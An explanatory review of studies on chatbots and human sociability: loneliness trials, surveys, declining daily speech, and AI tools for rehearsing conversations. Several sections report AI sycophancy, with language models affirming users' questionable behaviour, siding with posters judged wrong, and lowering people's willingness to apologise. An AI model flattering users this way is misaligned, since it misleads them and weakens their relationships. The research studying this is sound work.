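Several trials have taken the opposite approach to Zhao's and asked people to talk with a chatbot regularly. They have mostly found little effect on people's social lives.

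In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The comparison is useful because both groups spent the same time alone with a screen. Afterward, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships.

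The groups did differ on one measure. After one week and again after two, the Replika group agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now," but the difference had gone by the end of the trial. Chatting with Replika may have made them want company, or it may have left them feeling they lacked it. With about 78 people in each group at the end, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, so it rules out a large change in three weeks but not one the size of Zhao's.

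*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (β = 0.03) and socialised less (β = −0.05) at the end, after adjustment for their loneliness and socialising at the start.

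The trial was randomised, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it doesn't show that heavy use isolates people. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT for longer and seen fewer friends. The trial also had no group without AI. Participants as a whole reported slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising by the end, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

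The effects of the conditions the researchers did assign are less clear. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, provided they didn't use it for long. But in another version of the abstract, on the MIT Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effects.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendlier AI does more harm or good. They adjusted the internals of a language model to make it behave more or less like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion and showing interest in the user. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one version or another for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

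Friendly and unfriendly versions of the AI had about the same effect on people's social health, a measure that combined loneliness with how connected they were to friends and family. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so a large difference either way is unlikely. But this compares one kind of AI with another. Kirk's team also studied 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparing those groups gives weaker evidence.

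The friendly versions made people want more AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also made people sadder when conversations ended, even though people found them less engaging over the weeks. A month may have been too short for the change in what people wanted from AI to affect how much they saw their friends.

These trials are a weak test of whether AI displaces talk with other people. Fang's participants averaged just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, too little to take much time from other people. The trials also told participants to have conversations with AI, rather than to ask it questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. If AI mainly displaces small requests for help, as some of Zhao's results suggest, a trial of daily chats with Replika would not detect it.

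### What people lose when a chatbot takes a person's place

Li, Folk and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a person in a trial at the University of British Columbia, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. They recruited 296 students in their first term, many of whom had presumably just left their friends behind. For two weeks, each student did one of three things every day: text another first-year student they didn't know, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry.

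UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing an entry. The students paired with a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

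The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal friend, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li thinks the chance to give support may be what was missing with the chatbot, because people feel that they matter when they can help somebody else. Giving support could also matter for conversational skill. When a human partner fails a test, which Sam never does, the student has to work out whether to sympathise, joke or change the subject.

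A human partner may also have offered things that had little to do with the texting. De Freitas notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A stranger on the same campus might also greet someone in passing or introduce them to other people.

De Freitas's experiments with other colleagues were more favorable to AI. A conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. Both sets of findings could be right if getting to know someone new makes people feel better for longer than talking with a chatbot does.

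The UBC trial shows what someone would lose by texting a chatbot instead of a fellow student. It doesn't show that chatbots displace people, because the researchers decided who talked to whom. Someone with nobody to text would lose much less by texting a chatbot, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

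### Why surveys look worse than trials

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI for company are lonelier. The largest recent one is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had tried an AI companion also had a close human friend.

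Surveys like this can find a link between loneliness and using AI as a friend even if AI has no effect on anyone, because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of them use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of everyone else. A third of the people who use AI this way would then be lonely, compared with a seventh of those who don't.

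| | Use AI as a friend | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 200 | 600 |
| *Share who are lonely* | *33%* | *14%* |

In this example, AI users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though AI has not made anyone lonelier. This is called reverse causation, because loneliness, the supposed effect of using AI, is really the cause.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to separate the two directions by following more than 2,000 adults. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

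Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but greater chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Lonely people could turn to chatbots, become lonelier, and then use them even more. Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory.

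Reverse causation is probably not the whole explanation. Surveys include people who have talked to a companion for hours a day over several years, while trials mostly recruit people who weren't looking for one and ask them to talk to it for ten minutes. Ten minutes could be harmless even if three hours is not, so a trial could find no effect. Researchers can't ethically assign lonely teenagers to three hours a day, but they could pay existing heavy users to stop for a month, as Zhao's team did with people who use AI for practical tasks.

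An average can also hide differences between people. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a study that found lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This seems to conflict with Dunn's suggestion that companions may help isolated people most. But the finding doesn't settle whether the apps helped or hurt these users, since isolated people may confide in an app because they are already struggling.

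### People were already talking less

People were probably already speaking less when chatbots arrived. The psychologists Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl analysed recordings of more than 2,000 people, aged 10 to 94, from 22 studies conducted between 2005 and 2019. Participants carried a device that recorded snippets of sound at random moments during the day, which researchers can use to estimate how many words a person speaks.

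The Atlantic's *Another Symptom of Growing Isolation* reports that people spoke an average of 16,632 words a day in 2005 and 11,900 in 2019, a fall of 28%. The average fell by about 338 words a day each year, which is a little over two minutes of speech at a normal rate. The total decline is about half an hour of speech a day.

CBC News' *We're Not Speaking as Much as We Used To* reports a different fall, from 15,900 words in 2005 to 12,700 in 2019. But according to The New Yorker's *What Scientists Learned by Eavesdropping on Thousands of People*, 12,700 was the average across all the new recordings, a fifth lower than the average in Mehl's 2007 study. CBC seems to have treated the two studies' averages as figures for 2005 and 2019.

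Mehl came across the decline while repeating his 2007 study of whether women talk more than men, and at first thought that he and Pfeifer had made a mistake. The recordings also came from studies of other subjects, including, according to IFLScience, coping with breast cancer, adjusting to divorce and the social effects of meditation. If the later studies recruited quieter people, some of the decline would reflect who took part. Recruitment is unlikely to explain all of a fall this steady over 14 years, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

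Pfeifer and Mehl can't say what caused the decline in speech. It coincided with the spread of texting and social media, and CBC reports a steeper fall among younger people. In the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, Mehl says the missing words came from small moments throughout the day rather than one long conversation. The article mentions self-checkouts, satellite navigation and touchscreen ordering, each of which spares people a short exchange with a stranger.

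This looks much like what Zhao's team think happens when people ask AI a question they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Satellite navigation replaces little besides asking for directions, whereas a chatbot can also replace asking about a rash, a recipe or an email from the landlord. It would therefore be reasonable to expect the decline to continue or speed up. But these recordings stop three years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether it has, or what effect chatbots have had.

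### Does talking less make people worse at it?

Even if AI displaces conversation, people may not become less skilled at it. The trials and surveys above measured loneliness, well-being and time with others, not how well people talk or listen. A lonely person may still be good at conversation. Pfeifer and Mehl's figures show how many words people spoke, not how well they used them. CBC reports a concern that people's "gift of gab" may suffer, but the recordings provide no evidence that it has.

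The main reason for doubt is that people still talk a lot. Even at the 2019 average, a person speaks for a total of about 80 minutes a day. An adult who speaks 12,000 words a day instead of 16,000 still practices every day, and probably won't forget how to hold a conversation.

Zhao's experiment offers a little indirect evidence for this. Participants had more conversations when they went without ChatGPT, and they reported slightly more satisfaction with their social interactions than the comparison group did, though the difference was not quite significant. If years of asking ChatGPT had damaged their conversational skill, those extra conversations should have been awkward. Participants appear to have gone back to asking people things without much trouble, but they were adults who had learned to talk to people long before they had a chatbot.

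The variety of conversations may matter more than the number of words. The exchanges that AI replaces most easily involve skills that people don't practise much at home, such as approaching a stranger, admitting that they don't understand, or interrupting a busy colleague without annoying them. Somebody could talk to their partner all evening and still become reluctant to do any of these. Turkle worries that people avoid such exchanges because they are awkward.

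The loss would also be greater for some people than for others. A nurse who talks to 50 people a day would lose little by asking a colleague one fewer question, but for a man who lives alone and works from home, that could have been the only conversation of the day. Teenagers may be at more risk than either, because they are still learning to ask for help. One who takes every embarrassing question to a chatbot could reach adulthood with little experience of asking people.

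Researchers could test this with existing methods. Guingrich and Graziano recorded an interview with each participant at the start of their trial and asked the same questions again three weeks later. Listeners who didn't know each speaker's group could rate how clearly the speaker explained things in such recordings. To measure conversational skill, each participant could also talk with a stranger, who would then say whether they had felt listened to. Adding both tests to a longer version of Zhao's experiment would show whether people who began talking with others more again also became better at it.

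## Whether an always-agreeable partner makes human conversation less satisfying

An always-agreeable chatbot could make people enjoy their friends' company less, even if they see them as often as before. Suppose a woman has argued with her sister about who should host Christmas. At midnight she describes the argument to a chatbot, which answers at once, lets her go over it three times and tells her she had every right to feel hurt. The next day she tells a friend. He glances at his phone, asks which sister she means, and tells her she did spring the idea on everyone. If she compares him with the chatbot, he will seem slow and unsympathetic, even though he is behaving as he always has.

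She could also respond to the friend's remark by defending herself, admitting he had a point, or telling him he was being unkind and then patching things up. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot has fewer occasions to do any of this.

In *Against frictionless AI* (2026), Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht argue that AI takes the effort out of relationships and so removes difficulties that help people grow. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a similar case in *In defense of social friction* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie, Perry considers pushback, criticism and misunderstandings essential for moral growth. These arguments are close to Turkle's defence of the awkward parts of conversation, but researchers have now begun to test the idea in experiments.

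### How agreeable chatbots are

Sycophancy is easiest to see when the user has behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

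The AI replies seldom included an outright "you're right". In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and then referred to understanding the relationship beyond money.

The people in this comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who had no friendship with the writer to protect. Friends also hear one side of the story, and they often take that side. The gap between a chatbot and a friend may therefore be smaller than 49%, and friends are the people whose conversation might seem less satisfying next to a chatbot's.

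### What people with AI partners report

Some users say that an AI companion has changed what they want from people. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, one man said he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient". A woman said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, though she didn't consider this much of a problem. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), based on interviews with Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend, calls users' higher standards for a partner the "ideal partner effect". In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one participant reported being less tolerant of real friends.

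These accounts show that some people do make this comparison, but not how common it is, because the researchers sought out people who had romantic relationships with AI. Some of them may have turned to AI because they already found human partners disappointing. The comparison also didn't always favor the AI. Some of the women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* lowered their expectations of their AI boyfriends after the AI forgot who they were.

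### After one conversation

Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and colleagues ran five experiments on this question in early 2026, published as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. They first asked 228 participants what they want from a conversation about a personal problem. Participants considered care, recognition of their strengths and a sense of certainty more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical information about equally from both.

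In the second experiment, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Both versions ran on GPT-4o, but the neutral one had a second step that removed validating language. People rated the sycophantic version higher for making them feel good about themselves (*d* = 0.73) and for emotional support (*d* = 0.54), but no higher for information. The flattery gave people the kinds of support they look to their friends for.

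In the third experiment, 592 participants each described a personal problem and named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about it. They discussed the problem with one of the two AIs, then said how they expected a conversation about it with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both differences were somewhat larger when participants who had named a romantic partner were excluded.

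The title overstates this result. Participants predicted that the conversation would take more effort, but none of them went on to have it, and people often predict such things badly. A woman who dreads explaining the Christmas row to her friend may find that he understands within a minute because he has met her sister. Her prediction could still matter if it stops her from ringing him.

### After three weeks

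The fourth experiment, with 1,364 American adults, lasted three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or "challenging", meaning that it pointed out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. A fourth group used no AI. The conversations covered topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep.

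The table compares people who had the sycophantic AI with those who had the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (7-point scale) | 5.51 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20) | Yes |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points weaker (*d* = 0.19) | Yes |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points against 0.56 (*d* = 0.25) | Yes |
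| Feeling understood by other people | *d* = −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with others | *d* = −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | *d* = 0.01 | No |

Users of the sycophantic AI saw as much of other people as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by them, but enjoyed their company less. This fits the idea of a raised standard quite well. A statistical analysis attributed around 41% of the drop in satisfaction to the narrower gap between how well other people and the AI seemed to understand users. That analysis is weaker evidence than the drop itself, because the researchers randomly assigned which AI people used, but not how well understood they felt.

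A difference of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is small. The average person in the sycophantic group would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group, and friends would be unlikely to notice. Ibrahim's team had also preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies heavily on it. But the difference appeared after only 12 conversations with an AI that forgot everything between sessions, and it was not concentrated among people with few friends.

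The larger problem is that the study compared two AIs with each other. The sycophantic one may have made people enjoy each other less, while the neutral one had no effect. But the neutral one, with all its warmth removed, could equally have made people enjoy their friends more, in which case the sycophantic one may have done no harm. The group without AI could have settled this, but it took only the first and last surveys, and the researchers tracked social satisfaction in the weekly ones.

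People felt less understood by the challenging AI than by the sycophantic version, found it less helpful and came away less sure of their views, though their general mood over the three weeks was no different. The reported comparison of people's satisfaction with others is between the sycophantic and neutral versions, so it's also unclear whether arguing with a chatbot makes human disagreement easier to take.

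In the last experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave better advice.

### Making up after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied the second route to harm, through disagreement and repair. Their experiments measured how willing people were to apologise, act to improve the situation, or change something about themselves.

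In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, about matters such as household chores and relations with extended family. They then read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about leaving someone out, and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The percentages are the differences in average ratings between people with a sycophantic adviser and people with a critical one.

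| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for real disputes, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. This makes sense because people have usually made up their minds about their own quarrels, whereas the reply is much of the information they have about an imagined one. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined dispute. In an exploratory analysis of such letters, 75% of the critical group's contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group's.

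According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical AI in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing while flattery had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

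More willingness to apologise isn't always better. The live chats dealt with ambiguous conflicts from the participants' own lives, and some participants will have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also don't show what anyone did afterwards. Someone who leaves a chat feeling blameless may soften when they next see the other person.

Ibrahim's team suspected that participants in the three-week trial might have enjoyed other people less because the AI had turned them against the people they were complaining about. The team ran a further experiment with 1,099 people, who each had a single conversation about a conflict. Afterward, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

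The two sets of results are compatible. An AI that criticises people may get them to reconsider, while one that flatters them may have little more effect than a neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are also different, since someone can understand why a friend is upset and still see no need to apologise.

None of this research measured how well people apologize. Someone who is willing to apologize still has to name what they did, resist adding "but you" and cope if the other person is still angry. To see whether AI affects this skill, researchers would have to watch people use it. They could recruit pairs of friends and have one friend in each pair spend a month with a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Each pair would then talk over a real disagreement, and the other friend would say whether the conversation went well.

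### Talking with AI, or talking with a flatterer

These experiments are much better evidence about the effects of flattery than about the effects of talking with AI. Even a neutral chatbot is easier company than a friend in some ways, because it is available at any hour and will respond to the same story any number of times. If these qualities raise people's expectations of human company, they do so in every group that used AI, so detecting the effect would require a comparison with people who didn't use it. In the three-week trial, even people who used the neutral version came to feel slightly more understood by the AI.

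The little evidence that compares AI with something else is more reassuring. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, chatting with a companion app had no significant overall effect on relationships, though the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. But participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the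 AI than without it. If flattery hardened people's views, their decisions should have been further apart, which is what 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions expected.

When the researchers told the AI to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI brought people together by giving them information. Even a flattering adviser mentions things the user hadn't considered, and people who expect flattery can discount it.

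This is harder to do with a quarrel. The AI knows a good deal about investing, but all it knows about the sister is what the user has told it, so it has less to offer besides its verdict. Knowing about the flattery may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the AI less, but it did not detectably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a very small effect.

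### Whether a less agreeable AI would avoid the harm

The best evidence that design matters comes from the three-week trial, where people enjoyed each other's company more if their AI didn't flatter them. That supports removing flattery, but it doesn't show that a neutral AI is harmless, because the trial didn't include a comparison with no AI.

An AI can be less agreeable without being cold. In Cheng's first experiment, people's willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, and a warm, chatty reply had about the same effect as a machine-like one. Kirk's team likewise found that friendlier behaviour made no real difference to people's social health over a month. A chatbot could presumably say "that sounds like a horrible evening" and then ask what the sister thought was going on. Asking about the other person would be a sensible change, since the sycophantic replies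 in Cheng's experiments mentioned that person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose models that offer several perspectives or ask questions before giving an opinion, but they have not tested whether this works.

Users may not welcome a less flattering AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed everyday tasks with an "objective" AI were less satisfied (3.76 on average) than those who used the standard version (4.41), and they trusted it less. Making the standard version more sycophantic did not significantly improve either rating. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their extra-sycophantic AI less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. Companies therefore seem to have little to gain by adding flattery but could lose users by reducing it.

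Better memory could make the problem harder to fix. Ibrahim's team point out that remembering a user's past decisions and moods may let an AI make that person feel understood without flattery. The woman with the Christmas row would still have to tell her friend which sister she meant, but would no longer have to tell the AI.

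## Whether practice with AI makes people better at talking to people

The woman who argued with her sister about Christmas could also rehearse with a chatbot. She could tell it to play the sister, try out what she means to say, and start again if it goes badly. Barristers and salespeople have long practised on colleagues this way, but most people don't know anyone willing to rehearse the same difficult conversation several times in an evening.

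Practice tends to work when people repeat a task often, learn soon after each attempt what went wrong, lose little by making mistakes, and face harder versions as they improve. Real conversations offer little of this. Someone may ask for a pay rise once every two years, never learn why the boss refused, and be unable to take back a clumsy sentence.

People can practise a conversation with any chatbot as often as they like, without social consequences. Useful feedback and suitable difficulty take more work to provide, because ordinary chatbots make poor opponents. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) found in *Rehearsal* that GPT-4, when simply told to play the other side in a dispute, soon began to offer solutions, even if the user had suggested none. Someone practising with it could therefore win with almost any approach.

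### Rehearsing an argument

Shaikh's team, based mainly at Stanford University, built a better opponent using a theory from conflict research. In this theory, people in a dispute can appeal to interests ("I know you've been busy, so what would help?"), to rights ("we agreed to take turns") or to power ("do it or I'll tell everyone"). Threats tend to provoke more threats, so under the theory, people should discuss interests where they can. The full version has eight strategies, which also include making a proposal and conceding a point.

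A session with the system, also called Rehearsal, goes as follows:

1. The user chooses one of 12 disputes or describes their own. The simulated opponent starts out dissatisfied and sends the first message.
2. The user names the strategy behind the opponent's message. After two wrong answers, the question becomes multiple choice.
3. The user writes a reply. The system labels its strategy and suggests other replies, each scored from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to calm the dispute.
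4. The user can click to see how the opponent would probably respond to each version, then sends one.
5. The exchange continues until the system predicts that the opponent is satisfied.

To stop the opponent from giving in too soon, the system chooses a strategy for it before writing its message:

P(strategy, message | conversation) = P(strategy | conversation) × P(message | strategy, conversation)

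The system also keeps a running score of how close the dispute is to being settled, starting at the lowest value. When the researchers used the score without the strategy step, the opponent stayed angry whatever the user did. When they used both, the opponent became cooperative only after the user had discussed interests several times.

The researchers tested Rehearsal on 40 American adults. Everyone received a four-minute video and a written summary of the theory, and half also used Rehearsal to practise three disputes. Each participant then had a new dispute by text with a researcher who didn't know which participants had practised. The table shows how often people used each strategy in their ten messages.

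| Strategy | Video and summary only | With practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | Almost 0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The difference for interests works out to a *d* of about 1.2, which is very large, but the true effect could be much smaller because each group had only 20 people. The groups did not differ significantly on a quiz about the theory, so practice seems to have changed people's behavior more than their knowledge.

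This is better evidence than most, because participants had to deal with a person afterwards. But that person followed the same theory as the software, retaliating when threatened and softening after repeated cooperation, and a real sister might do neither. The test also came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. The trial shows that practising with AI works better than watching a video without practising, but it didn't compare AI with practising with a friend.

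Knowing how to make peace also doesn't make people want to. Two of the people who had practised appealed to interests only once in the final dispute. One explained that the other person had been rude from the start and said, "I did not want them to get their way".

### Responding to good and bad news

Noora, another system from Stanford, teaches autistic people the narrower skill of responding when someone mentions good or bad news. It presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful" and asks whether this is positive, neutral or negative. The user then replies to the statement, and a language model grades the reply and explains the grade. Confetti appears on the screen after a good reply, such as "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?" If the user writes something like "Well mine isn't", Noora gently corrects them and shows a better example written by the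 researchers.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested Noora on 30 people aged 11 to 35. Half were asked to answer ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the other half stayed on a waiting list. Before and after the four weeks, each person talked by video for 20 minutes with a specialist, who mentioned at least five pieces of good or bad news.

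| | Suitable responses before | Suitable responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Noora | 17% | 51% |
| Waiting list | 29% | 31% |

Based on the paper's test statistic, a randomly chosen Noora user had about an 84% chance of improving more than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list. In nearly all the final conversations, the specialist didn't know which group the participant was in.

The Noora group had more room to improve, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test anyway. The researchers had to replace the first ten people assigned to Noora because a fault had caused the app to show them statements that didn't call for empathy. The specialist's remarks closely resembled the ones in the app, and a reply as short as "Bummer" counted as a success. The trial therefore shows that people can learn from AI to notice when a remark calls for empathy and respond to it when talking with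 a person, but not whether the rest of their conversation improved.

A second study tested the skill at work with three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, who began using Noora at different times (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Job coaches started short conversations with them and mentioned, for example, feeling overwhelmed.

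One intern went from responding suitably about half the time to between 75% and 100% of the time, and another improved from an average of 29% to consistently high scores. The third eventually reached 90%, after the researchers let him dictate his replies to Noora instead of typing them. The interns started at different times, so an unrelated event at the hospital is unlikely to explain all three improvements. Three people is a very small sample, but the coaches tested them without warning in the place where they needed the skill.

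When such conversations go wrong, the non-autistic person may need practice too. *NeuroWise* (2026) describes a system that trains them. In one scenario, the user brings home Thai food when pizza was planned, and has to discuss it with Alex, a simulated autistic partner. A bar on the screen shows Alex's stress, and when it rises sharply, a coach suggests a response, such as offering choices instead of applying pressure.

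### What happens without feedback

Practice with AI can make people worse at talking to people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 94 novice counsellors to text with three simulated patients in a 75-minute session. Half of them could read AI feedback on their replies during the second conversation.

Participants who received feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had told them (*d* = 0.32 to 0.39). Those who practised without feedback improved at neither, and their replies became less empathetic (*d* = −0.52). In the final conversation, the two groups differed in empathy by 0.72 standard deviations.

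Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients' reactions explain this. The patients were sceptical of advice, so the counsellors learned to give less unsuitable advice, even without feedback. But the patients responded much the same to warm and cold replies, so counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be warm, and many concentrated on gathering information and solving the problem.

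Feedback also mattered in a much larger experiment. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 American adults comforted an AI character who was facing a problem such as losing a job or a relative's cancer. Each person had three four-minute text chats, and some received coaching between chats.

| Coaching | Effect on empathy score, in standard deviations | People who clearly improved |
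|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
| Two short videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The AI coach got people to ask more questions, acknowledge feelings and give less unrequested advice. An AI model scored the conversations, but human judges mostly preferred the ones it scored higher. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a conversation held after AI coaching to one held before it about two-thirds of the time. The videos lasted only a minute and a half in total but produced more than half as much improvement as the AI coach, so some of the benefit comes from simply telling people what helps.

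The coach doesn't seem to have made everyone sound alike. People repeated a whole sentence from its suggestions in only about 1% of conversations, though they reused a three-word phrase, such as "it sounds like", in about a quarter. Their replies were still far more varied than those AI models wrote for the same task.

Both experiments tested people on simulated characters, so participants may have partly learned what works on an AI. Neither included a group that practised with a person.

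Feedback from AI doesn't always help. In a pilot study of *FaciliTrain* (2026), which simulates group discussions for people learning to lead them, participants who received AI feedback learned techniques about as well as those who practised on their own.

Learners may also misjudge which feedback helps them. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students who practised aloud with AI patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it. The students most liked comparing their own words with an AI suggestion and then writing a new version. They rated this method 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole session without AI feedback.

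But students asked fewer good questions in the session after their favourite kind of review. Louie and colleagues suggest the students may have been trying out other techniques. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several skills and the class was small.

### Feeling readier

Many training studies measure only whether people feel more confident, which is a poor guide to how well they do. In 87% of the self-ratings in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the AI judge agreed in only 9% of cases. People who considered themselves naturally empathetic were no better at comforting the character than anyone else. Confidence can also fall as skill rises. After the final dispute in Shaikh and colleagues' trial, participants rated themselves as less cooperative than before. Those who had practised with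 the system reported more forcing and less yielding than the others, although they had made fewer threats.

The following studies therefore say little about skill:

- Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, compared medical students' ratings of their own communication after practising with an AI patient and with an actor.
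- *Social robots in adult psychiatry* describes a trial with 15 autistic young adults, seven of whom had practice job interviews with a humanlike robot while eight studied common questions. All of them then faced a human interviewer, but the researchers measured only confidence and a stress hormone. A person was also controlling the robot remotely.

Some studies have also measured performance. *Conversate* (2024) cites studies in which practising for job interviews with a virtual character worked as well as practising with a human interviewer. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, 82 medical students trained for two hours with either an AI patient or a person playing a patient. The AI group then scored higher for communication (18.5 against 17.3, *d* ≈ 0.5).

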